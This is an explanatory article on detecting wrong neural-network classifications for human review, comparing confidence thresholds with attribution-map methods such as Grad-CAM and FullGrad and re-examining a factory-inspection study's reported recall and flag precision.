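# Flagging unreliable AI predictions by comparing a model's decision with its explanation

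## Sending doubtful predictions to a person, and what attribution maps show

Many factories inspect parts with a camera and a neural network. The network is a classifier, meaning it assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here "sound" or "defective". Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?*, trained such a network on photographs of electrical commutators and tested it on 121 others, 16 of which had a surface defect such as a crack. The network classified one of the 16 as sound with a confidence of at least 0.95, where 1 is complete certainty, so a rule that held back every "sound" prediction with confidence below 0.95 would still have let the part through.

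Safeguards against such errors usually send only the classifier's doubtful cases to a person. These cases are hard to identify without knowing the right answers. One proposal uses an attribution map, which scores each part of an input (a pixel, a region, a word) by how much it contributed to the classifier's output. The software flags a case for review if the map does not fit the decision, for example if a diagnosis of pneumonia rests on a corner of the X-ray outside the chest. A simpler and much older method is to flag cases where the classifier's confidence is low.

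### From scores to a withheld answer

The last layer of a classifying network produces one raw score per class, known as a logit. The softmax function turns these scores $z$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A part that scores 4 for "sound" and 1 for "defective" gets a probability of 0.953 for "sound". If the scores differed by 1 instead of 3, the probability would be 0.731. The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and this top-class probability is the most common measure of confidence.

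Other systems compare a single score with a threshold. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) set a separate threshold for each finding on a chest X-ray and count the finding as present, a positive call, when its score is above that threshold. Confidence is then the margin, or the distance between the score and the threshold. With two classes and a threshold of one half, the margin and the top-class probability rank cases in the same order. With more classes, the gap between the two highest scores serves as the margin.

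A classifier can withhold an answer when it is too likely to be wrong. The pattern-recognition researcher C. K. Chow derived the best rule for doing so in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and a withheld answer has a loss of $c$, somewhere in between. If the most likely class has probability $p$, answering has an expected loss of $1-p$. The best rule is therefore to withhold whenever $1-p \geq c$, or equivalently $p \leq 1-c$, the form in which *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives it for any number of classes. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through an example with two classes and $c = 0.2$, where the classifier answers "positive" if the probability of the positive class is above 0.8, answers "negative" if it is below 0.2, and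 withholds in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 therefore lead to the same decision. With two classes, $p$ is always at least one half, so having a person check a case reduces the expected loss only if the loss from the check is less than half the loss from an error.

All this assumes that $p$ is the true probability, but a network only estimates it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class to partly correct the problem.

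O'Neill and Costello (2026) point out in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* that a low probability can also have two different causes. There may be too little data about similar cases, or there may be plenty of data that rule out a firm answer. For example, if 100 people have identical records and exactly 50 of them have the attribute in question, either prediction is wrong for half of them. Because of the first cause, a confidence threshold withholds answers most often for small groups, including minorities.

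Current detectors keep Chow's structure but change the score. In *RAT*, Yan and Weng (2025) describe the general scheme with a confidence function $C(x)$ and a threshold $\tau$, accepting the prediction if $C(x) \geq \tau$ and otherwise treating it as an error. Their own $C(x)$ is the size of the smallest change to the input that would alter the prediction, since they reason that errors tend to be close to a boundary between classes. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) applies the scheme to networks that combine several kinds of input, where the top-class probability can still serve as the score. Researchers use the terms misclassification detection and failure detection for the task of telling wrong predictions from right ones without the true labels.

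### How to measure a flagging rule

A flag marks a prediction for a person to review. The review rate is the share of predictions that are flagged. Two other figures measure how well the flagging rule works: the share of all errors that it catches, and flag precision, the share of flagged predictions that are wrong. Adjusting the rule to catch more errors usually lowers its precision.

The trade-off is easy to see in Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, who trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes such as cat, dog and automobile. On 10,000 test images it made 708 errors. Ranking the images by top-class probability and reviewing the least confident ones gives these results:

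| Review rate | Errors caught | Flag precision | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 425 (60%) | 42.5% | 3.14% |
| 20% | 610 (86%) | 30.5% | 1.23% |
| 30% | 665 (94%) | 22.2% | 0.61% |
| 50% | 700 (99%) | 14.0% | 0.16% |

The first 1,000 reviews find 425 errors. Increasing the number of reviews from 3,000 to 5,000 finds only 35 more, and 8 errors remain in the half of the images where confidence is highest.

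The first and last columns are points on the risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts without review, and risk is the error rate among those predictions. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. The network above has an AURC of 0.0086.

A second summary figure, the failure-detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random correct prediction has a higher score than a random wrong one. Suppose a classifier gets three images right, at confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80, and two wrong, at 0.90 and 0.60. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score that carries no information has an AUROC of 0.5. Gogulapati's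 network reaches 0.923.

A detector can have a good AUROC and still be unusable. In *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors*, Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues argue that because AUROC averages over all thresholds, it does not help in deciding about any particular prediction. They also want detectors judged on flag precision, because a detector that mostly raises false alarms is of little practical use.

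*RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) describes a steel-inspection system that sends a case to a person if the top-class probability is below 0.90 or less than 0.10 above the runner-up's. On 270 test images, this rule flagged both of the classifier's errors, but also 235 correct predictions. With a review rate of 87.78% and a flag precision below 1%, the inspectors would have had almost as much work as without the classifier.

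### Confidence as the standard trigger

Using confidence requires no extra computation, and it works better than one might expect. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) established top-class probability as the baseline for other methods to improve on. Top-class probability detected failures with an AUROC of 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on the ten-class photographs and 0.82 on film reviews classified as favourable or unfavourable.

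A more recent text example is *Sem-Detect* (2026), a system that sorts peer reviews of scientific papers into human-written, AI-generated and AI-polished. Its confidence averages 0.91 for correct predictions and 0.72 for wrong ones. With a confidence threshold of 0.80, it classifies 79% of the reviews automatically, at 94.7% accuracy, and sends the rest to a person.

Adding another signal often fails to improve on this, and can make the results worse. When Gogulapati combined two confidence scores with a measure of how far an image lies from typical members of the predicted class in the network's internal representation, the AUROC fell from 0.924 to 0.881. This result comes from one network and one rather crude distance measure.

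Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, ran a much broader study, with 201 evaluations of a different method, which alters the image slightly, by a small rotation or a little blur, and checks whether the prediction changes. On unaltered test data, this did worse than top-class probability in every family of models they tried. They also proved why it should be largely redundant. A small alteration can flip a prediction only if the margin is small relative to the distance that the alteration moves the scores, so a flip mostly indicates a small margin, which the original output already contained. The distance itself added little, since among predictions with similar margins it separated right from wrong at an AUROC of only 0.515.

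The same argument applies to any proposed second check, including attribution maps. A signal may correlate strongly with errors and still add nothing useful beyond the model's confidence if it only measures the margin indirectly.

A confidence threshold can't separate errors from correct predictions that have the same confidence. General overconfidence is a different problem, because an engineer can raise the threshold if all confidences are too high. On 1,000 images that Gogulapati held out from training, for example, average confidence was 0.981 and accuracy was 92.4%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute such high confidence to the exponential in the softmax formula, which turns small differences between scores into large differences in probability. Their digit classifier gave pure random noise a confidence of 91%.

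The factory data contain many errors of that second kind. Dong and colleagues ran a second test on 1,004 parts, 110 of them defective, and the network passed 19 of the defective ones. Flagging every pass with a confidence below 0.95 picked out 15 parts, but only 2 of them were defective. The other 17 defective parts had passed with confidences above the cut-off. Dong and colleagues call such predictions "in-distribution yet confidently wrong", meaning that the network errs even though the part looks much like those in the training data. They report only one cut-off. A higher one would probably have caught more defective parts, but it is unclear how many sound parts it would also have flagged.

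Confidence can be even more misleading when an attacker computes tiny changes to an image that push the network towards a wrong answer. When Kalita and Singh used confidence to separate untouched images from attacked ones, the AUROC was 0.37. A value below 0.5 means that the attacked images tended to have higher confidence. The check with small alterations, which was redundant on ordinary data, reached 0.83. It also beat the margin on images with added noise, although a detector that used it did not generalize to kinds of distortion absent from its training data. So a second signal can add information, at least when something has corrupted the first.

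Using a classifier in a new setting can have a similar effect, even without an attacker. Classifiers moved to a different hospital often make errors that Chapagai and colleagues call silent, because the wrong outputs look no less confident than the right ones.

### What an attribution map contains

An attribution map, which many papers call a saliency map or heatmap, has one number for each region of the input, whereas confidence is a single number for the whole input. Software usually displays the map as a coloured overlay on the image.

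Grad-CAM is the method that appears most often in work on flagging. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Grad-CAM* for convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a small grid that records how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM normally computes its map from the last of these layers, because that layer responds to whole parts of objects and still preserves where they are.

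The method starts with a class $c$ and its raw score $y^c$, before the softmax. For every cell of every feature map $A^k$, it computes the gradient, which measures how much $y^c$ would change if the value in that cell rose slightly. Each feature map's weight is the average of the gradients over its $Z$ cells.

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{m=1}^{Z}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_m}$$

It then adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative values to zero. (The function that does this is the ReLU.)

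$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Suppose a network has two feature maps of four cells each, and we want the attribution map for the class "defective". The gradients for the first feature map are 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, which average 0.5. Those for the second are −0.1, −0.5, −0.2 and −0.4, which average −0.3.

| Cell | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | Weighted sum | Final map |
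|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | −0.9 | 0 |

Nearly all the evidence for "defective" is at the top left. Cells with negative sums lower the score for this class. Selvaraju and colleagues remove such cells because they probably belong to some other class. When they were kept, the maps sometimes covered more than the target object.

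The map depends on the chosen class. If the score for "sound" responds in exactly the opposite way, its weights are −0.5 and 0.3, and its map shows 0.6 at the top right, 0.9 at the bottom right and nothing on the left. Grad-CAM can therefore produce a map of the same image for every class, including those the model did not choose. The maps are also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was 14 by 14 cells, and the software stretched it over the full image.

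*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the inside of the network. LIME hides random selections of words or image patches, records how the output changes, and fits a linear model to the results, counting versions closer to the original more heavily. It then uses the linear model's weights as the attribution map.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, which uses a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among players to calculate how much each feature contributes to a prediction. SHAP adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the model's expected output, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. The contributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the model's average output.

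An attribution map can look wrong and still accurately show what the model used. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The map for one post gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The word was a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right label in the training data but has no causal link to it.

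The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) distinguishes a map's plausibility from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how well the map matches the evidence a person would expect, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the classifier used, which takes separate tests to establish. The review describes a plausible but unfaithful map as the more worrying combination, because nobody can tell it from a good one by looking.

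To flag a prediction using an attribution map, software has to compare the map with something and measure the mismatch. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU). A cut-off first divides each map into marked and unmarked cells. The IoU is the number of cells marked in both maps divided by the number marked in at least one. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions.

In the invented example, a cut-off just above zero marks the two left-hand cells of the "defective" map. If an inspector's outline of the crack covers the two top cells, the two regions share one of the three cells they cover between them, so the IoU is 1/3. Raising the cut-off to 0.5 leaves only the top left cell marked and raises the IoU to 1/2, although neither the network nor the image has changed. Dong and colleagues set the cut-off with Otsu's method, a standard procedure that calculates it for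 each map from the spread of that map's values.

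## Why disagreement might signal an error, and four cases that test the idea

When a model gives a sound part and a cracked part the same confidence, their attribution maps may differ, because the two scores can come from different regions of the images. Dong and colleagues therefore propose judging a prediction by the model's internal reasoning. If the model classifies a part as sound because of a shadow at the edge of the photograph, there is reason to doubt the prediction at any level of confidence.

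### The argument in five premises

For a system to catch and correct errors this way, five things have to be true.

1. The map shows what the classifier used. If it does not, a mismatch may come from the method that produced the map and reveal nothing about the decision. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested classifiers of semiconductor wafers and found that the faithfulness of the maps varied by more than a factor of two, depending on how well the mapping method suited the network.
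2. There is a sound reference, meaning the thing that the software compares the map with. It could be a region that a doctor has outlined, or the maps of earlier correct predictions. If the reference is wrong or too narrow, the software flags good predictions that rest on other evidence.
3. Mismatch is commoner among errors than among correct predictions. If it is equally common in both, flagging is no better than picking cases at random, however faithful the maps are.
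4. Mismatch tells more than confidence does. Otherwise a confidence threshold would catch the same errors, and nobody would need to compute a map.
5. The reviewer corrects what the software flags. If the reviewer agrees with the classifier's mistake, the error stands. A reviewer can also overturn a prediction that was right.

On the chest X-rays that Chapagai and colleagues studied, the concentration of a positive call's map on the chest was almost unrelated to the margin, so it was not just another measure of the model's confidence. But in five of the six combinations of network and hospital, it barely separated right calls from wrong ones.

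### Four cases

Single examples can't show how often a premise holds, but they do show how it can fail.

In the first case, the model's answer is right but its explanation points to the wrong evidence. *Automated Processing of eXplainable Artificial Intelligence Outputs in Deep Learning Models* (Floreale, Baraldi and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that used drone photographs to classify the shells of power-line insulators as healthy, broken or damaged by flashover, an electric arc across the surface. The network correctly classified one shell as having flashover damage, but the map explaining that decision highlighted the ID tag printed on the shell. Strong reflections had made the damage barely visible. The software that compared the maps scored this one as very different from those of other correctly classified shells.

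The comparison worked as intended here, but a reviewer would have found no error to correct. The result is still useful to the developers, because it shows that the network sometimes uses the tag as a shortcut and may misclassify other shells with tags. Another correctly classified shell also got an unusual score, but only because its map covered nearly the whole image. Reviewing it would not have helped the maintenance crew, and probably not the developers either.

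The reverse case, a wrong answer with a map in the right place, is a bigger problem. The same network classified a healthy shell as damaged because of a stain that looked like flashover damage. The map highlighted the stain and the software scored the map as normal, so the error went undetected. A reviewer might not have caught it either, since the image measured only 133 by 133 pixels and Floreale and colleagues found it hard to tell what had caused the stain.

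In *Safer Skin Lesion Classification with Global Class Activation Probability Map Evaluation*, Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) report that their classifier misdiagnosed a skin lesion even though its activation map was concentrated on the lesion, where a dermatologist would want it. They call explainability "a lens into model attention, not a validation of correctness".

Such errors go undetected because an attribution map shows a location but not which feature there mattered. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) tested how much maps help people in three tasks. The maps helped people detect a biased classifier and identify new strategies a classifier had learned, but none of the mapping methods helped them understand why a classifier had failed. The maps also stopped being useful when the important regions of different classes looked alike, no matter how faithful the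 maps were. Stains and flashover damage look alike, as do many harmless and dangerous moles. Better maps would therefore not solve the problem as long as the software compares only locations.

In the third case, the model gives a right answer based on valid evidence that differs from what people would use. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) computed maps for a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in ordinary text. When asked what type of court a photograph showed, the model correctly answered that it was a clay tennis court. Its map covered the orange surface and the lines, whereas people had concentrated on the player. The model also correctly answered a question about which way a boat was moving. Its map covered the oars and the splash, whereas people had concentrated on the hull.

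Software that used the human maps as its reference would have flagged both answers. The mismatch comes from the reference, since the surface of a court is better evidence of its type than the player is. Such large differences are normal. Across the dataset, the rank correlation between Shen's maps and the human ones was only 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the other methods compared had lower correlations. Yet hiding the top 5% of image patches reduced the model's confidence in its answer by nearly the same amount whether Shen's maps or the human ones ranked the patches. Two quite different maps can therefore both mark evidence that the model uses.

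Shen also gives examples that support the idea. The model described a men's restroom as unisex, and its map highlighted the sinks instead of the urinal. It named a ceiling lamp as the light source in a room lit by the sun, and the map largely missed the window. A comparison with the expected region would have caught both errors. In a third example, the model listed noodles among the foods in a picture that contained none. The map for the word "noodles" highlighted an area with nothing like noodles. But the model's confidence in the word was already low, so a confidence threshold could have caught the error without the map.

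In the last case, the model predicts that nothing is there, which is the usual result in many inspection jobs. For example, about 85% of the labelled wafers that Jia and colleagues used have no defect pattern. A map for "defective" should highlight the defect, but a map for "sound" has no obvious region to highlight.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) explain in *What is Missing?* that a map does not show the absence of something because attribution methods divide the credit for a prediction among features that are present in the image. In the invented network from the previous section, the first feature map supplies the evidence for "defective" and has a weight of −0.5 in the map for "sound". On a flawless part, that feature map is zero in every cell, so it contributes −0.5 × 0 = 0 everywhere. The score for "sound" is high because no crack has lowered it, but none of the cells shows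 this.

Real networks can also use absences as evidence, such as recognising an Irish setter partly by the lack of a snout typical of other breeds. Hesse and colleagues reveal such evidence by computing the map for "Irish setter" on pictures of other dogs, where the wrong snout is present and gets a negative score. This shows what the network relies on in general, but not whether a particular verdict of "nothing there" is correct.

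To check a decision on a single image, software can use the map for the class that the network rejected. Dong and colleagues observed that when their network missed a defect, the map for "defective" still tended to mark it. A map concentrated on one spot supports a positive call but casts doubt on a negative one. Chapagai and colleagues also found that their convolutional network's maps were more concentrated for missed findings than for correct negatives. However, the missed findings had scores not far below the threshold, so the margin between score and threshold already identified them. A concentrated map can also be a false warning, because many sound parts in the factory data have marks that resemble defects.

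### Errors, shortcuts and unfamiliar inputs

A review system can try to detect wrong predictions, predictions that rest on a shortcut, or inputs unlike the training data. A method that detects one of these well can still be poor at detecting another, though papers often treat them as one problem.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes an experiment that shows the difference between detecting a shortcut and detecting an error. A network trained on images with a planted marker was 98.0% accurate on test images with the marker and 63.0% accurate on those without it. On the marked images, the Grad-CAM map always peaked on the marker. Software that flagged all of these maps would detect the shortcut every time, but 98 out of every 100 flags would be on correct predictions. On the unmarked images, where many more predictions were wrong, the map still peaked at the marker's usual place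 92% of the time. That is a strong reason to retrain the network, but flagging nearly every image wouldn't help a reviewer find the wrong predictions.

Attribution maps can also miss shortcuts. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) report that tracing predictions back to particular regions of the training images exposed shortcuts, based on planted patches, that ordinary attribution maps did not.

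A study's choice of target affects its results. Floreale and colleagues want to find both errors and shortcuts, but they calculate flag precision from errors alone. A flag on the shell with the ID tag would therefore lower their precision, even though they describe finding such cases as a benefit.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also different from detecting errors. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images and measured how many of a network's errors it would catch. Even when the unfamiliar images came from classes the network had never learned, so that every answer about them was wrong, the detector missed more than 7% of all errors in most tests, because the network also made errors on familiar images. A perfect detector can also reject many correct predictions. Making photographs twice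 as bright reduced one network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, so rejecting all the brightened images would discard about four correct predictions for every wrong one.

A network's confidence does not reliably show whether an image resembles its training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a network trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of the two. They also trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. They scored each image by how far its internal representation lay from those of the training images. This score separated the dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, because the network's training had not required the features that distinguish dogs from cats. If such a network labels a dog as a cat, its attribution map may well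 cover the animal's face, as it would for a real cat.

### When errors are rare

Even if mismatches are much more common among errors, most flags can still be false alarms. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions and 20 are wrong. If the maps fail to match the reference for 60% of the errors and 10% of the correct predictions, the software flags 12 of the 20 errors and 98 of the 980 correct predictions. Only about 11% of the 110 flagged predictions are errors, and the software misses the other 8 errors.

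In general, if a share $r$ of predictions is wrong, and the software flags a share $h$ of the errors and a share $f$ of the correct predictions, then

$$\text{flag precision} = \frac{rh}{rh + (1-r)f}$$

With $h = 0.6$ and $f = 0.1$, precision depends heavily on how common errors are:

| Errors per 1,000 predictions | Errors flagged | Correct predictions flagged | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|
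| 20 | 12 | 98 | 11% |
| 100 | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| 300 | 180 | 70 | 72% |

The last row resembles the conditions in part of the insulator study, where 16 of the 49 shells that the network classified as flashover in one test were not flashover. A method that looks precise there could produce mostly false alarms on a production line with few errors. For half of the flags to be right when only 20 of 1,000 predictions are wrong, the software could flag at most 12 of the correct ones, or 1.2%.

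A flag precision of 11% may be acceptable if a missed defect has serious consequences and a check takes little effort. At that precision, reviewing 110 flagged predictions finds about 12 errors, while reviewing 110 at random would find about two. Confidence is a fairer comparison than random review. In Gogulapati's test on 10,000 photographs, the least confident tenth of predictions contained 60% of the errors and only about 6% of the correct predictions. At those rates, a confidence threshold would find 12 errors among 1,000 predictions with about 73 reviews instead of 110.

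The map might still be worth adding for the 8 errors that the confidence threshold misses. If it flags 60% of those and 10% of the remaining correct predictions, it finds about 5 more errors and requires about 97 more reviews. This assumes that the map detects confident errors as well as it detects others. If it mostly flags errors where confidence is already low, it will find fewer than 5, with almost the same number of extra reviews.

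## Comparing a map for one class with a map of everything the network noticed

When a network misses a defect, software has no obvious reference to compare its attribution map with, because someone would have to inspect the part to outline the defect by hand. Dong and colleagues instead compare two kinds of map computed from the same image. A Grad-CAM map shows the evidence for one class, while a FullGrad map marks nearly everything the network responded to, whichever class it supports. If the network classified the part as "sound" but most of the area marked by FullGrad overlaps the Grad-CAM map for "defective", the part goes to an inspector.

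The method works on an already trained network with two classes. It checks only "sound" predictions, so it can find missed defects but not sound parts that the network wrongly rejects.

### What a FullGrad map contains

A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants called biases. Most gradient-based maps ignore the biases, even though they can supply much of the final score. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, designed FullGrad to include them. They proved that if the network's only non-linear step is the ReLU, its score $f$ for an input $x$ splits exactly into a part from the input and a part from the biases $b$:

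$$f(x) = \nabla_x f \cdot x + \nabla_b f \cdot b$$

For example, a tiny network that computes $3 \times \mathrm{ReLU}(2x + 1) + 4$ gives a score of 19 for $x = 2$. The gradient with respect to $x$ is 6, so the input accounts for 6 × 2 = 12 of the score. The inner bias accounts for 3 × 1 = 3 and the outer bias for 4, which makes 19 in total.

In a convolutional network, each filter adds its bias at every position, so its bias terms form a grid that software can display as a map. FullGrad takes the absolute value of every term, rescales each grid to run from 0 to 1, stretches it to the size of the image and adds up all the grids:

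$$S = \psi(\nabla_x f \odot x) + \sum_l \sum_k \psi(g_{l,k})$$

Here $\psi$ stands for the first three operations, $\odot$ multiplies cell by cell, and $g_{l,k}$ is the grid of bias terms for filter $k$ in layer $l$.

The absolute value removes the sign, so evidence for a class looks the same as evidence against it. In a two-class network, this can make the maps for both classes identical. Each training step that pushes one score up pushes the other down, so the two scores tend to respond to the image in opposite ways. If the gradients for "sound" are the negatives of those for "defective", their absolute values are equal, and so are the FullGrad maps. Grad-CAM keeps the sign, so its two maps cover different regions. The example images in the paper by Dong and colleagues show both patterns.

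Dong and colleagues suggest that the cause is instead FullGrad's use of every layer, including early layers that do not yet distinguish the classes. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, did find that features closer to the input are less sensitive to class. Both causes may contribute, but the missing sign also matters by itself. Srinivas and Fleuret tried to turn images of the digit 8 into a 3 by deleting the pixels that a map marked as evidence for 8 and against 3. Deleting the pixels chosen by standard FullGrad shifted the network's log-odds towards 3 by 8.3 on average, compared with 12.9 for a version without absolute values, although both figures varied widely between images.

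Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) measured the difference between the methods in *Do Explanations Explain?* by placing two small computed patches on an image of random noise. Each patch raised the score of one class and left the other class's score nearly unchanged, so a class-specific map should move from one patch to the other when the class being explained changes. Grad-CAM scored 0.18 and FullGrad scored 0.93, on a scale from 0 (the map moved completely) to 1 (the map stayed the same).

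FullGrad also gave high values to a patch that had no effect on the class in question. This is a serious fault in a map meant to explain a decision, but appropriate in one meant to show everything the network detected.

### From two maps to a flag

The software first divides each map into marked and unmarked cells, using Otsu's method. For every possible cut-off, this method calculates

$$w_0 w_1 (\mu_0 - \mu_1)^2$$

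where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of cells below and above the cut-off, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are their average values. It keeps the cut-off with the highest result, which is the one that best separates high values from low ones.

The score then compares the marked regions:

$$\Delta\mathrm{IoU} = \mathrm{IoU}(\text{defect map}, \text{FullGrad}) - \mathrm{IoU}(\text{background map}, \text{FullGrad})$$

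The defect map is the Grad-CAM map for "defective", and the background map is the one for "sound". The score ranges from −1 to 1, and the software flags a "sound" verdict if the score is above 0.2.

Suppose the network passes a part with a crack across the top left of the image. In this invented example, bold type shows the cells that Otsu's method marks:

| Cell | Defect map | Background map | FullGrad |
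|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | **0.8** | 0 | **0.9** |
| Top centre | **0.6** | 0 | **0.8** |
| Top right | 0 | **0.6** | 0.1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | **0.5** | **0.7** |
| Bottom centre | 0 | **0.7** | 0.2 |
| Bottom right | 0 | **0.8** | 0.1 |

For FullGrad, a cut-off between 0.2 and 0.7 splits the cells into two groups of three, with averages of 0.8 and 0.13, and gives a result of 0.11. A cut-off between 0.7 and 0.8 gives only 0.07.

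The defect map and FullGrad share two of the three cells they mark between them, so their IoU is 2/3. The background map and FullGrad share one of six, so their IoU is 1/6. ΔIoU is therefore 0.5, and the part goes to an inspector.

On a flawless part, FullGrad should mostly mark ordinary surface, which the background map also covers. For example, FullGrad might mark three cells, while the background map marks those three and one more, and the defect map marks only one cell elsewhere. FullGrad's IoU is then 0 with the defect map and 3/4 with the background map, so ΔIoU is −0.75 and the method accepts the network's verdict. If the network recognises sound parts only by the absence of cracks, the background map may be nearly blank, and the score will depend on the faint values that remain.

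Otsu's method sets a separate threshold for each map, so dividing every value in a map by ten would leave the same cells marked. A faint trace of a crack counts as much as a strong one. This helps catch missed defects, where the evidence was too weak to change the model's decision. It also causes false alarms, because a harmless stain that raises the "defective" score only slightly can produce the same marks as the crack in the table.

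### Strengthening faint defects

Some missed defects leave too little trace even for this. Dong and colleagues therefore add an optional step, adversarial enhancement, which alters the image before the software computes the maps:

$$x^{t} = x^{t-1} + \alpha \frac{\partial y_1}{\partial x^{t-1}}$$

Here $y_1$ is the raw score for "defective" and $\alpha$ is the step size. Each step changes every pixel in the direction that raises this score. Dong and colleagues take two steps with $\alpha = 0.01$.

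Attackers use the same technique to fool networks. Here it is meant to make anything that looks like a defect more prominent. But the software can't distinguish defective parts from sound ones, so it has to alter the images of both, which also makes a stain look more like a crack.

### Results on factory images

Both test datasets come from the industrial company Kolektor. *Segmentation-Based Deep-Learning Approach for Surface-Defect Detection* (Tabernik, Sela and colleagues, 2019) introduced KolektorSDD, which has 399 images of commutator surfaces, 52 of them with visible cracks. *Mixed supervision for surface-defect detection* (Božič, Tabernik and Skočaj, 2021) added KolektorSDD2, which has more than 3,000 colour images and defects ranging from small scratches and spots to large surface imperfections.

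Dong and colleagues trained VGG16, a standard convolutional network, on each dataset. On KolektorSDD2 they also trained a version with an attention module, an add-on that learns which features and positions to emphasise. The table counts only parts that the network classified as defect-free.

| Network and test set | Flagging rule | Missed defects flagged | Sound parts flagged | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
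| VGG16, KolektorSDD | Confidence below 0.95 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 105 | 0% |
| VGG16, KolektorSDD | ΔIoU | 1 of 1 | 21 of 105 | 4.5% |
| VGG16, KolektorSDD2 | Confidence below 0.95 | 2 of 19 | 13 of 887 | 13.3% |
| VGG16, KolektorSDD2 | ΔIoU | 10 of 19 | 64 of 887 | 13.5% |
| VGG16, KolektorSDD2 | ΔIoU with enhancement | 17 of 19 | 468 of 887 | 3.5% |
| With attention, KolektorSDD2 | ΔIoU | 10 of 14 | 118 of 881 | 7.8% |
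| With attention, KolektorSDD2 | ΔIoU with enhancement | 14 of 14 | 631 of 881 | 2.2% |

Dong and colleagues report the last row as 100% recall. Recall is normally the share of all defects that the network finds, and the network with attention found 96 of 110, or 87.3%. Dong and colleagues left the other 14 out of the calculation once the software had flagged them, which made it 96 out of 96. An inspector still has to find those 14 among 645 flagged parts. A rule that flagged every "sound" verdict would also reach 100% by this calculation.

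The same applies to the plain VGG16 network, where ΔIoU raised the reported recall from 82.7% (91 of 110) to 91.0% (91 of 100). The share of defects that the factory catches would be 91.8% if the inspector recognised all 10 flagged defects, and would stay at 82.7% if the inspector missed them all.

Catching 14 out of 14 also leaves the true catch rate uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that extends down to about 77%. A method that catches 77% of missed defects in the long run would still catch all 14 in about one of every 39 sets of 14.

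The enhancement may have added little. On the network with attention, ΔIoU alone left 767 parts unflagged, 4 of them defective. If the enhanced version kept all the earlier flags, it flagged another 517 of these parts, including all 4 defective ones. Flagging 517 of the 767 at random would catch all 4 about one time in five.

### Comparing the methods at an equal number of reviews

Dong and colleagues conclude that confidence is not an effective way to tell whether the model has erred. But on KolektorSDD2 their confidence rule sent only 15 parts to the inspector, while ΔIoU sent 74. The two rules found almost the same number of defects per part reviewed, with flag precisions of 13.3% for confidence and 13.5% for ΔIoU. The 13.3% figure is very uncertain, because one defect more or fewer among the 15 parts would have changed it to 20% or 7%.

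A fair test would flag the 74 passed parts with the lowest confidence. To match ΔIoU, the 59 parts added to the original 15 would have to include 8 missed defects. If differences in confidence above 0.95 didn't help identify missed defects, the added parts would include about one. Dong and colleagues don't report the confidences, so ΔIoU could do clearly better, the same or worse. Precision usually falls as the number of reviews rises, as it did in Gogulapati's photographs, which favours ΔIoU.

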